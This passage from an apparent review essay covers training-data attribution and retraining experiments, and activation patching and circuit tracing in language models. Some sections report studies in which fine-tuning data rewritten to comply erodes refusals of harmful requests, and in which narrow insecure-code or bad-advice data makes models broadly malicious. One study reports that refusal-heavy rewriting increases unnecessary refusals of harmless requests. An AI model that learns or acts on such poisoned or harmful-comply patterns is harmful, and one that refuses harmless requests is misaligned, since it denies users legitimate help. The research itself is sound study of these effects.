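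MAGE is designed to reproduce the whole table of scores as closely as possible, and SPELL is designed to predict retraining. With 100 backward passes for 500 CIFAR-10 images, MAGE had an overall error of only 16% but an LDS of 0.34. SPELL had an overall error of 78% and an LDS of 0.45. The overall error depends mostly on the few queries with large scores, while the LDS counts every query equally. A table of scores can therefore have a low overall error and still explain most individual outputs badly.

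Chen and colleagues also ran a full backward pass for every query, as MAGIC does. The LDS for 1% removals was 0.91 on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten seeds, and 0.995 for a language model they fine-tuned on short stories. The methods that need much less computation lose about half of that accuracy.

### The optimizer, the learning rate and the length of the run

Many methods that follow the training run assume plain SGD even when the model was trained with AdamW. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this assumption matters in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*. AdamW keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, so an example continues to affect updates for many steps after the model trains on it. Their method, AdamW-influence, tracks an example's effect on both the weights and the two averages, and requires about three times the computation.

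They compared it with an efficient version of SGD-influence by leaving one example at a time out of a single training step and then continuing the run. The table gives each method's rank correlation with the true effects at the highest and lowest learning rates (step sizes) in their main results.

| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
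| | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Deng and colleagues summarize the improvement as 10% to over 300%. Percentages are a poor measure because the largest gain, 500%, raised the correlation only from 0.015 to 0.090. The gains for the two language models are more impressive.

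Most of the remaining error came from treating each step's response to a change as linear. A higher learning rate increases this error at each step, and the errors build up more when more steps remain. When only a few steps remained, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at every learning rate tested on the digit networks.

Some of the best agreement figures come from runs in which the network hardly changed. The digit networks trained for only about 80 steps, and at a learning rate of 0.00001, AdamW moves each weight by roughly 0.001 at most in that time. Agreement was poorest at the highest learning rates, where training altered the networks most. The effects of early examples are also the hardest to estimate, because the most training steps follow them, yet these examples may have shaped all later learning.

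Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors on the digit networks, so researchers could at least tell which scores to distrust.

### A model learning arithmetic

Lee and colleagues tested MAGIC on small language models as they learned a skill from scratch. Half of the training text came from the web, and the other half was synthetic arithmetic of four types. Worked examples gave a problem and its step-by-step solution in a fixed format. Verbal procedures described such steps in English ("Multiply by 2 to get 34"), and code traces presented them as lines of a program. Primitive facts were isolated equations such as 88 × 2 = 176.

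The arithmetic training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The test had 200 problems of the second kind, such as starting with 7, adding 45 and multiplying by 3. Models trained without the arithmetic solved none of them. The main model, with 152 million weights, solved all 200 a third of the way through its training.

#### Full runs and short windows

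Lee and colleagues first applied MAGIC to the whole training run of a model with 86 million weights, which took 30,518 steps. The running sensitivity Δₜ grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backward. Even at 0.4%, this growth compounds over the full run to a factor of about 10⁵³, far beyond what ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent. As a result, 44.7% of the training blocks (passages of 512 tokens) had no finite score, presumably the earliest ones, since the backward pass reaches them last.

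Limiting the size of Δₜ made all the scores finite but did not make them accurate. The LDS was 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. Each figure comes from only 12 retrained models, too few to distinguish it from zero, but both are far below the near-perfect agreement that MAGIC had achieved on CIFAR-10.

They then studied short windows of training, starting from a saved checkpoint, training for 100 more steps on new blocks, and attributing only those steps. For the main model they chose four checkpoints, which solved 0, 17, 89 and 174 of the test problems. To check each window, they retrained it 48 times with a random 1% of the blocks missing. The median LDS was 0.86 in the window that started from the checkpoint that solved 17 problems and 0.99 in the other three.

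Lee and colleagues tried TracInCP on two 152-million-weight windows, using only each window's first checkpoint, which reduces the method to a simple product of gradients. It scored 0.21 and 0.13. Its scores did not predict the results of retraining, although its ranking of arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful seems sensible. SOURCE exceeded the team's computing budget.

Attribution failed over longer windows. In the smaller model, with 256 blocks per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for windows of 100 steps, but 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400. Smaller batches also made the scores worse, and Lee and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of batch size from that of window length.

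The scores from the successful windows reliably show which blocks affected 100 steps of further learning from a given state, but not which blocks gave the finished model its skill. Each window is a new branch from a checkpoint, with larger batches than the original run and blocks that the original run had not yet reached. Within a window, the loss fell but accuracy changed by a few problems at most.

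#### What carries over to another run

Lee and colleagues next compared windows that used the same blocks but differed in batch size, optimizer or the constant under AdamW's square root. The block rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Changing the seed gave correlations between 0 and 0.08. The most influential 5% of blocks in one run overlapped with the most influential 5% in another about as much as expected by chance.

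The block rankings from the runs with large batches and with a different optimizer, Muon, had a correlation of only 0.01. Inaccurate scores can't explain this, because both sets of scores predicted retraining well in their own runs. The LDS was at least 0.97 for the large-batch windows and 0.84 for the Muon window. So the runs really did differ in which blocks mattered more than their neighbors.

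Patterns across whole families did carry over. Lee and colleagues divided each family's share of the most helpful and most harmful 5% of blocks by its share of the data, so chance would give a ratio of 1. They also deleted each whole arithmetic family separately, removing 3,200 of 25,600 blocks, and trained on the rest for eight passes from the checkpoint at which the model solved 17 problems. They used three seeds for each deletion.

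| Blocks deleted | Share of most helpful blocks | Share of most harmful blocks | Problems solved afterward (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.21 | 1.23 | 144 |
| Web text (a quarter of it) | 0.16 | 0.19 | 163 |
| Random blocks | n/a | n/a | 148 |

Without worked examples, the model solved none of the problems with any seed, including the 17 it could solve at the start. After random deletions of the same size, it solved 148 on average. Deleting worked examples also reduced accuracy to zero in the 86-million-weight models, including two that had learned no arithmetic before a separate phase of training on it. Deleting primitive facts also lowered accuracy each time, but by less. The gain from deleting web text is hard to interpret, because the deletion raised the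 proportion of arithmetic in the remaining data.

The scores alone would not have shown that worked examples were beneficial. Worked examples were overrepresented among the harmful blocks almost as much as among the helpful ones, and their average score was close to zero. Individual blocks moved the loss strongly in both directions. The four arithmetic families ranked in the same order by helpful scores as by how much deleting them hurt performance, but a match would occur by chance one time in 24.

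The results support two kinds of claim about structuring causes. The first is about a single run, for example that one block lowered the loss more than another. Retraining can confirm such a claim, but that gives no reason to expect the same of the next model trained on the same data. The second is about a kind of data, for example that training on worked examples gave the model this ability, which held across seeds and several models. Dretske wanted to explain why a type of internal state causes a type of movement, and claims about kinds of data fit that aim better.

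The role of a single example isn't always so fleeting. The effects of the training images in Feldman and Zhang's pairs persisted when averaged over thousands of networks. The arithmetic corpus, by contrast, contained hundreds of thousands of worked examples from which a model could learn much the same thing. When many examples are interchangeable in this way, which ones influence the model most probably depends on chance differences in training order and initial weights.

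Even a repeatable finding about how a kind of data affects a model depends on what the model learned before. Lee and colleagues trained one 86-million-weight model on computer code and another on web text, then gave both the same 800-step phase of arithmetic. The model trained on code then solved 130 problems, and the one trained on web text solved 26. Yet deleting code traces from the arithmetic phase did no more harm than deleting random blocks. Attribution within that phase treats the earlier training as fixed, so it could not have shown how much the earlier training on code contributed.

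The deletions also don't show which feature of the worked examples mattered. They were the only family in the same format as the test, and the models were very sensitive to format. On a separate set of problems, models that reached up to 99% accuracy in some formats reached at most 2% when the same problems were written as ordinary English questions. The model without worked examples may have lacked the ability to chain two operations, or it may have lacked only familiarity with the format in which it had to answer.

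## Testing which property of the data did the work

Lee and colleagues' deletions did not show which feature of the worked examples mattered, and neither does a list of influential examples. Dretske claimed that C came to cause M because C indicated F, but F is only one of a training example's many properties. The sentence "The keys are on the table" has a plural subject, but it also mentions furniture, is six words long, and has a plural noun directly before its verb. An attribution method gives the whole sentence a single score, which does not separate the effects of these properties.

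To find out which property mattered, researchers can change F in the training data, keep the other properties as constant as possible, and retrain.

### What the claim predicts

Let C be an activation pattern that indicates a plural subject, and let M be a high probability for "are". If C came to cause M because it indicated plural subjects, the link depended on a plural verb being the correct continuation in the training texts when C occurred with a plural subject. We can use this claim to predict what retraining on changed texts would do.

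| Change to the training data | Prediction | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the sentences in which a plural verb follows a plural subject | The model doesn't learn to prefer "are" | It still prefers "are" |
| Keep those sentences, but choose the number of each verb at random | The model doesn't learn to prefer "are" | It still prefers "are" |
| Remove equally many sentences that don't bear on agreement, such as "The keys fell" | The model learns the preference as before | The preference weakens as much as in the first test |

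Randomizing the verbs is a cleaner test than deletion, because deletion also removes words and topics and reduces the amount of text. With random verbs, the model still trains on the same subjects and could still form a state that indicates plural subjects, but that state would no longer predict the verb. The equivalent for Dretske's rat is to keep the light but deliver the food at times unrelated to it.

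Real results often fall between the extremes. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rewriting History* that a property of the data can help cause a behavior even if the behavior has other causes and persists without that property. This is the right standard for saying that sentences with plural subjects contributed to the preference for "are". Dretske's "because" requires more, since if most of the preference survived the removal of all these sentences, the fact that C indicated plural subjects would explain little of why C causes M.

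A preference may survive a deletion because the filter missed some sentences. If the preference disappears, the model may have formed C without linking it to M, or it may never have formed C. Only a model that formed C without the link matches Dretske's rat, and a test that measures only the model's outputs can't distinguish the two possibilities.

Influence scores can suggest which property to test. If the ten highest-scoring sentences all have plural subjects, that property may have mattered, but the scores don't confirm it, because plural subjects are common anyway. Retraining on changed data tests the hypothesis. If two properties always occur together in the data, even retraining on subsets of it can't separate their effects.

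### Removing a construction from the corpus

Sindlinger and colleagues wanted to know whether influence scores find the data that a behavior depends on, so they first had to establish by retraining which data that was. They used a parser to find every sentence containing a certain grammatical construction, then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without those sentences. The corpora ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The models used the GPT-2 architecture, with about 125 million weights for the smaller corpora and 356 million for the largest.

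They chose four constructions that seemed likely to depend on specific kinds of sentences:

- Existential "there", which allows "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars".
- Reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself" rather than "herself".
- Negative polarity items, which are words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation.
- Wh-islands, a restriction on questions that they illustrate with "Which girls ran?" as opposed to "Which ran girls?".

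A model passed a test item if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability than its ungrammatical partner, so guessing would score 50%. The test had 100 pairs for polarity items and 1,000 for each other construction. Each cell of the table gives the full model's accuracy, then the filtered model's.

| Construction | 68M tokens | 130M tokens | 1.3B tokens | 5.6B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
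| Existential "there" | 91.7 → 68.5 | 97.1 → 87.5 | 98.1 → 93.4 | 98.1 → 91.3 |
| Reflexives | 58.1 → 61.7 | 59.6 → 56.9 | 74.7 → 30.5 | 75.0 → 49.9 |
| Polarity items | 34.0 → 18.0 | 41.0 → 26.0 | 73.0 → 46.0 | 86.0 → 54.0 |
| Wh-islands | 21.8 → 12.6 | 22.0 → 19.5 | 39.3 → 27.8 | 58.7 → 44.5 |

Reflexives fit the first prediction best. With 5.6 billion tokens, the full model chose correctly three times in four, while the model trained without reflexives did no better than guessing. With 1.3 billion tokens, the filtered model scored far below 50%, so it tended to prefer the wrong form. With the two smallest corpora, even the full models had learned little about reflexives, so filtering could make little difference.

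The largest model still scored 91.3% on existential "there" without the sentences that supposedly taught it the pattern, which seems to count against the claim. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that the filter missed some noisy sentences and that the pattern is easy to learn. The figures are consistent with this, because filtering lowered the score most with the smallest corpus. A filter that misses 1% of the relevant sentences leaves about 80 times as many of them in the largest corpus as in the smallest. But the figures would be the same if other kinds of sentences also taught the pattern.

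The result for polarity items depends on the scoring method. Summing the log-probabilities of the tokens favors shorter sentences, and adding the required negation makes the grammatical sentence longer. When Sindlinger and colleagues divided the sum by length, accuracy in the largest models fell only from 99% to 91%. They argue that dividing by length lets the filtered model pass some items for the wrong reason. Neither score is neutral, so the size of the effect is uncertain. For wh-islands, the best full model scored only 58.7%, which leaves little learning to explain.

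#### Facts survive the filter better than grammar does

Sindlinger and colleagues also applied the method to facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. They considered only facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times in the corpus, and they counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in three different phrasings. For each fact the full model had learned, they removed every sentence containing both names, as well as every sentence containing only one of them, unless that one was very common.

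Accuracy fell from 18.8% to 15.1% on 601 facts from the general corpus, and from 20.5% to 17.3% on 3,221 facts from Wikipedia. These net drops understate how much the set of learned facts changed. The full model for the general corpus had learned about 113 facts, and the filtered model lacked 52 of them. On Wikipedia, the filtered model lacked 261 of about 660. The filtered models must therefore have gained about 30 and 160 facts, respectively, that the full models didn't know.

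Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the loss of competing answers. With Warsaw removed from the data, for example, a model may become more likely to name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. Chance probably also contributed. They used one seed, and the two models in each pair started from the same weights but trained on their data in independent orders. Training a third model with the same number of random sentences removed instead would show how much of the difference came from the facts themselves.

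Still, more than half of the learned facts survived the removal of the sentences that paired their names. The filter may have missed variants of the names. A model can also guess well from general tendencies or related facts, as Chang and colleagues' model may have done when it used a man's first name to place his death in Addis Ababa. If a fact survived because the model could guess it, "the model learned it from sentences that state it" would be the wrong structuring explanation.

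### What indirect evidence contributes

Sindlinger and colleagues used the retrained models to check the influence scores. They included only test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, because only those answers depended on the removed data. For each item, they scored 5 million training sentences by their influence on the grammatical sentence minus their influence on the ungrammatical one. They then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the construction.

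For the largest model, the best influence method reached 86% for existential "there" (on only 69 test items), 51% for polarity items (on only 33), 50% for wh-islands and 30% for reflexives. For facts, both names appeared in at most 35% of the top ten results from the general corpus and at most 26% of those from Wikipedia. BM25, the word-matching search, reached 100% for reflexives, so the corpus contained plenty of sentences with reflexives.

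Most of the other sentences in the top ten were also related to the construction in some way, so these low percentages don't mean that the rest was noise. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" might support "the boy hurt himself", because in both a masculine pronoun refers back to a boy. Sentences with only a negation, or only a polarity item, supported polarity items. As the training corpus grew, the top ten for reflexives contained fewer reflexives.

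Such indirect evidence may mean that researchers described F too narrowly. Perhaps the relevant state in the model indicates the gender of an earlier noun, and the model learned to use it for all pronouns, including reflexives. But the filtered models did no better than guessing on reflexives, even with 5.6 billion tokens of data that still contained sentences like "the boy hurt his knee", so indirect evidence alone was not enough. It may have helped in combination with the reflexives, like two documents that each contain half of a fact. Training a model on data with the reflexives but without the indirect sentences would test this.

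Sindlinger and colleagues review earlier experiments with conflicting results on how much models can learn from indirect evidence. Misra and Mahowald removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a corpus and found that models still learned the construction from related ones. Oba and colleagues put invented words into the training data. Models learned how to use an invented word with reflexives from direct examples but not from indirect evidence.

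For facts, the match was looser. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences contained only one of the two names, and 19% contained both. About 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues think these ranked highly because they had scaled every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. A few sentences stated the same relation for a different answer, or contained a phrase like "capital of" but neither name. Some of these could have taught the model what kind of answer to give, but a dateline containing a city's name is more likely to have ranked highly because of the method.

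### Removing facts during training

Nadkarni and colleagues tested one property, the appearance of two names in the same document. They used the 1- and 7-billion-weight versions of OLMo 2, a family of language models whose developers published the training data and checkpoints. They went back to an early checkpoint and repeated the next stretch of training with selected documents replaced and the others in their original order. The stretch lasted 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger. They looked at facts that the original model first got right at the end of the stretch and kept getting right afterward.

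Replacing every document that contained both names, such as "France" and "Paris", reduced accuracy on these facts but left it 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always giving the most common answer. This replaced at most 4.7% of the documents. Replacing every document that contained either name completely prevented the models from learning these facts, but it replaced 17% to 44% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case, so the models had not become worse in general.

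The first result is only weak evidence against the importance of the pairing, because each model had trained on other documents before the stretch began, and some of those probably contained both names. A model might also have connected the two names through a third. The second result is harder to interpret in Dretske's terms, because a model that gets no text about France may not form a useful internal state for France, leaving nothing for training to link to "Paris".

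Nadkarni and colleagues also added pairings. They moved documents containing both names from the next stretch of data into the current one, replacing unrelated documents. The models then learned many, but not all, of the facts earlier. This complements the deletions by showing that more pairing produces more of the behavior.

Documents can't be chosen by pairs of names when a question doesn't involve two entities, so for three multiple-choice benchmarks Nadkarni and colleagues used search methods to choose which documents to replace. Replacing the documents that BM25 ranked highest lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 89.8% to 48.3% on SciQ, a set of science questions, but only from 89.8% to 76.0% on MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. Always choosing the most common answer would score 25% on SciQ and 27% on MMLU. Replacing the documents chosen by a neural search method had less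 effect. Shared words, which BM25 uses to rank documents, were therefore a fairly good guide to the documents behind the SciQ answers and a poorer one for MMLU.

### Keeping the examples and changing the pairing

In a further experiment, Nadkarni and colleagues kept the documents and edited the pronouns. Language models are often better at working out whom a pronoun refers to when its gender matches the stereotype for a profession. The researchers chose professions for which OLMo 2 showed this bias, found the documents that mentioned them, and changed every pronoun of the stereotypical gender to the other gender. After retraining, both models showed less bias, both for professions stereotyped as male and for those stereotyped as female.

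This is close to the second test in the table of predictions. The documents kept their topics, their length and nearly all of their wording, so the change in behavior must have come from the pronouns. But the edit reversed the pairing, whereas a clean test would have randomized it. A document that once had a male engineer now had a female one, and the model could learn a new association from it. Some of the reduction in bias may therefore come from this new association. Similarly, mislabeling images flipped more of the datamodel predictions than removing them did.

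Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, broke the link between facts and names throughout training. Before training began, they replaced the names of people, places and other entities with labels that gave the entity's type and a number. A person had the same label throughout a document but usually a different one in the next. A model could still learn that presidents sign laws, but it could not connect facts about the same president across documents. The software that replaced the names missed an estimated 10% to 13% of them.

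A standard model with the same design and amount of data, trained on the original text, served as the comparison. At 1.7 billion weights and 2.5 billion training tokens, the standard model answered 34.7% of the questions in LAMA, a benchmark of factual knowledge, without any supporting text, and the anonymized model answered 3.9%. When the questions came with a text that contained the answer, the anonymized model answered 48.5% and the standard model 43.2%. Removing the names therefore eliminated most of the model's recall of facts but not its ability to read them from a text, as the hypothesis predicts.

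However, the fall in recall was partly due to the experiment's design, because Cohen and colleagues also replaced the names in the test questions. If a question asks for the capital of a country identified only by a numbered label, it has no answer, whatever the model learned in training. The improvement in reading is better evidence, because the supporting text provides what the model needs. As a control, they also corrupted the training text in other ways, including shuffling the names, but these improved reading only marginally. Training on shuffled names and then asking about real ones would test recall more directly, since the model would know the names but would have trained on the wrong pairings.

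#### Rewriting compared with deletion

Deleting and rewriting the same examples can have very different effects. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, in the fine-tuning of four language models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. The researchers ranked the fine-tuning examples by their influence on abstention and took 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the user's instructions and rewrote the responses so that they either abstained or answered. For comparison, they made the same changes to random examples. Every run started from the same base model and used the same data order.

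Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted from the influence scores. Other weights worked no better. Rewriting the responses moved abstention in the intended direction in all four models, and by more than rewriting random examples did.

They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in one 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives the model's scores on HarmBench, a set of such requests, where a higher score means safer behavior. With the data unchanged, the model scored 0.841.

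| Change | Examples rated most helpful to refusal | Examples rated most harmful to refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Only rewriting the responses to comply made a large difference on this benchmark, and the choice of examples clearly mattered. The choice mattered less on another set of harmful requests, where the same rewriting reduced the score from 0.792 to 0.334 for the examples rated most helpful and to 0.346 for random ones. Rewriting the most helpful examples to refuse worsened the model's score on XSTest, which checks for unnecessary refusals of harmless requests, from 0.516 to 0.252.

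Luo and colleagues conclude that influential examples affect behavior in a way that reweighting doesn't reveal. They add that rewriting an example isn't the change whose effect an influence function estimates, and that they use the scores only to choose where to intervene. This limits what the experiment can show about structuring causes. The rewritten responses are new training data, so their effect shows what a model can learn from a refusal or a harmful answer in that position, but not what the model learned from the original response. Similarly, if an experimenter started to reward the rat only when the light was off, its new habit would be little evidence of how it acquired the old one.

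Deletion is the more relevant test for the original behavior, and its weak effect counts against the claim that the selected 2.5% of examples were necessary. They may still have contributed. The remaining examples may have taught the same thing, and the base model may already have had much of the tendency. A fairer test of the pairing would give each selected instruction the response from another randomly chosen example, which would break the pairing without systematically teaching the opposite.

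### Attributing an internal concept

So far, the measured behavior has been an output M, but Dretske's claim is also about the internal state C. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) include an internal state in the attribution. They note that ordinary influence functions, which use the loss on one test output, often favor training texts that share that output's wording. A researcher may want to know why a model gives malicious advice, but the loss on a single malicious reply also depends on everything else the reply mentions.

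Their method starts with a direction v in the space of a layer's activations that corresponds to a concept, such as malice. Researchers can find such a direction by comparing a model's activations on texts that do and don't express the concept. Let a(x; θ) be the layer's activations on a test input x. Concept Influence sets the measurement to

φ(θ) = v · a(x; θ),

which is how strongly the concept is active on that input. The rest of the influence formula stays the same. The score estimates how much a training example raises or lowers the activity of the concept.

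Kowal and colleagues tested this on fine-tuning datasets that make a model broadly malicious, although the examples come from narrow areas such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples by several methods, removed those with the highest scores, retrained, and had another language model rate how evil the new model's answers were. They report that Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could produce a more malicious model than training on the whole dataset. With insecure code, the rating rose from about 1 to roughly 10 on a 100-point scale.

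Ordinary influence functions and Concept Influence linked one reply to different training topics. A fine-tuned model had answered a question about revenge with advice on using a weapon, and had also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by topic with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features. The top groups for ordinary influence functions included legal terms, tax relief and food, while those for Concept Influence included slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. Removing whole groups of examples and retraining again favored Concept Influence, and this test is better evidence than how sensible the topics sound.

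A much simpler method, the vector filter, also did well. It scores a training example by v · a(z), the activity of the concept when the model reads that example. It uses no gradients and took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. On a real fine-tuning dataset of conversations written by people, it gave the best results of all the methods. Training on the 5% of the data that it rated safest produced a model that followed instructions as well as one trained on everything, with a malice rating of 0.8 instead of 2.3. But the vector filter sometimes failed completely on a dataset of mathematical mistakes, where the harmful examples don't look malicious.

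The filter finds examples that express a concept, without estimating a retraining counterfactual. Its success shows that those examples are often the ones from which a model learns the concept. But when a model learns malice from wrong arithmetic, the property of the data that caused the behavior differs from the one the behavior displays, and a method based on resemblance will miss it.

Concept Influence comes closer to Dretske's C than scores based on an output do, but it covers only part of his claim. It estimates which examples made the internal state more active, and the retraining measured what happened to the output. Neither step shows that the state causes the output, or that it came to do so because of what it indicates. Researchers could learn more by looking for the state in the retrained model. If they randomized the verbs in a corpus, Dretske's account of the rat predicts that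 the retrained model would still have a state that indicates plural subjects, but that this state would no longer raise the probability of "are". If the state were missing, the pairing of subjects with verbs would have been necessary for building the indicator as well as for giving it its effect.

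## Retraining compared with activation-level attribution of one output

Activation-level attribution credits one output to internal states or components while the weights stay fixed. Researchers can test whether an internal state C causes an output M by changing C in the trained model and seeing whether M changes, without going back to the training data. This provides evidence about whether C causes M now, whereas retraining provides evidence about how C came to cause M.

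### Changing activations in a finished model

The simplest method is ablation, in which researchers set a component's activation to zero and run the rest of the network as usual. If the probability of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" falls from 0.90 to 0.40, the output depended on that component.

Ablating a component by setting it to zero may give it a value it never has in normal use, so the network's response can be a poor guide to how it usually works. Activation patching instead replaces the component's activation with its value from another prompt. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with three runs. The first uses the original prompt, "The keys to the cabinet", the second uses an altered prompt, such as "The key to the cabinet", and the third uses the altered prompt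 but restores one activation to its value from the first run. If the probabilities of "are" in the three runs are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.70, restoring that activation recovers about three quarters of the difference between the first two.

Patching can also test what an activation represents. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. Researchers might hypothesize that one of its hidden states holds the sum of the first two. On the input [4, 5, 6], that state should hold 9. They copy its value into a run on [1, 3, 5], and if they are right, the output changes from 9 to 14. A network that adds correctly could still fail this test, because it might compute the total another way.

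Patching every component of a large model separately takes many runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For an activation a, the estimate is

(a_original − a_altered) · ∇ₐφ,

where the gradient comes from the run on the altered prompt. Like an influence function, this extends a derivative in a straight line.

Such estimates are much easier to check than influence scores, since each check requires running the model, not training it. *FlyHack* (2026) checked them for all 604 connections in a vision model whose wiring follows a map of real neural connections. It replaced each connection's signal with its average value and compared the true effects with gradient estimates. Estimates designed for that replacement had a mean rank correlation of 0.872 with the true effects, while estimates designed for setting the signal to zero had a correlation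 of only 0.126. A claim that a component mattered is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the value that replaced the component's signal.

### One answer traced step by step

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model works out that the state is Texas or has memorized the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

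The researchers used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, to build a more readable substitute for parts of the model. Single neurons often respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a network called a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the outputs of the model's multilayer perceptron layers from 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognizable meaning. For each prompt, the substitute keeps the original attention patterns, which govern how information moves between words. It also includes error nodes, which make up the difference between the substitute's activations and the original's. An attribution graph then shows the active features and how each affects the others.

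In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut around this two-step route.

Because the graph describes the substitute model, Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's main steps in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they instead suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

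This is strong evidence that a state representing Texas helped produce the original answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that such an intervention tests whether an explanation is true of the internal state, because the result could have refuted the explanation. Reconstructing an activation from a description is a weaker test, because a false description can also allow this.

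The Dallas prompt is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) cautions that the connections that carry an intervention's effect may not be the ones that produce the behavior without the intervention.

#### How much the graphs leave out

The substitute model matches the original exactly on a prompt only because the error nodes add back whatever the features miss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that when the transcoder's reconstructions fully replace the original activations, the two models agree on the most likely next token for only about half the prompts from a standard text collection.

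*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) scores the graphs on completeness and replacement. Completeness is the share of the input to a graph's nodes that comes from features or the prompt, weighted towards the nodes that matter most to the output. Replacement is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node. On 100 prompts, the best of four transcoder designs scored 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement, so nearly two fifths of the influence passed through error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Even small losses compound along a path. If 90% of the influence avoids error nodes at each of five steps, only 59% avoids them all the way.

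The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar problem with earlier circuits built from sparse features. The circuits the researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of 0.21, on a scale where 1 means a circuit performs as well as the full model.

Even a graph with few errors can show the wrong steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested transcoders on a small model with known internal steps. The transcoders could replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step computations and still match the model's behavior. Common training penalties encourage this because they favor explanations with few active features. In the Dallas case, the same mistake would produce a graph that goes straight from "Dallas" to "Austin" even though the model uses Texas. A step missing from a graph is therefore only weak evidence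 that the model skips it. The Sacramento result is still good evidence that the Texas step is real.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid the substitute altogether by using gradients to trace circuits through a model's own neurons. They report that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders.

### Two interventions on the same output

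Let θ* be the weights that the learning algorithm A produces from the full dataset, so θ* = A(**1**), and let φ measure the output for one prompt. Changing an activation from a to a′ has the effect

φ(θ*) − φ(θ*; a ← a′).

The group-removal effect of a set of training examples G is

φ(A(**1**)) − φ(A(**1**₋G)).

Retraining and activation-level attribution start from the same output, since φ(θ*) and φ(A(**1**)) are equal. Activation-level attribution subtracts the output of the same model with an altered activation, while retraining subtracts the output of a model with different weights that runs normally. Both differences can be causal effects by Woodward's standard.

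| | Changing an activation | Changing the training data |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers change | An internal value while the model processes a prompt | The examples, before training starts |
| What they hold fixed | The weights and the prompt | The learning algorithm, the seed, the order of the remaining data, and the prompt |
| What may differ as a result | Later activations and this output | The weights, all activations, and outputs for any prompt |
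| What the result explains | How this prompt led to this output | How the model came to respond to the prompt in this way |
| Contrast | This output and not that one now | A model that answers this way and not another |
| What it helps predict | What this model does if someone changes the same state again | What a model trained on different data would do |
| What it helps repair | This model, by suppressing or editing a component | The next model, by removing or correcting training data |

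The Sacramento experiment explains why the model answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento" on this occasion, but not why the Texas features lead to "Austin" rather than "Houston". A model trained on texts that called Houston the capital of Texas might use the same two steps and answer "Houston". Testing this would require changing the texts and retraining, which Lindsey and colleagues did not do.

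Supporting Dretske's full claim requires evidence from both retraining and activation-level attribution. Ablation and patching leave the model's training history unchanged, so they can't show that C acquired its role because of what it indicated. Retraining can test that, but a change in the output alone doesn't show which internal state was responsible.

### A model with two weights

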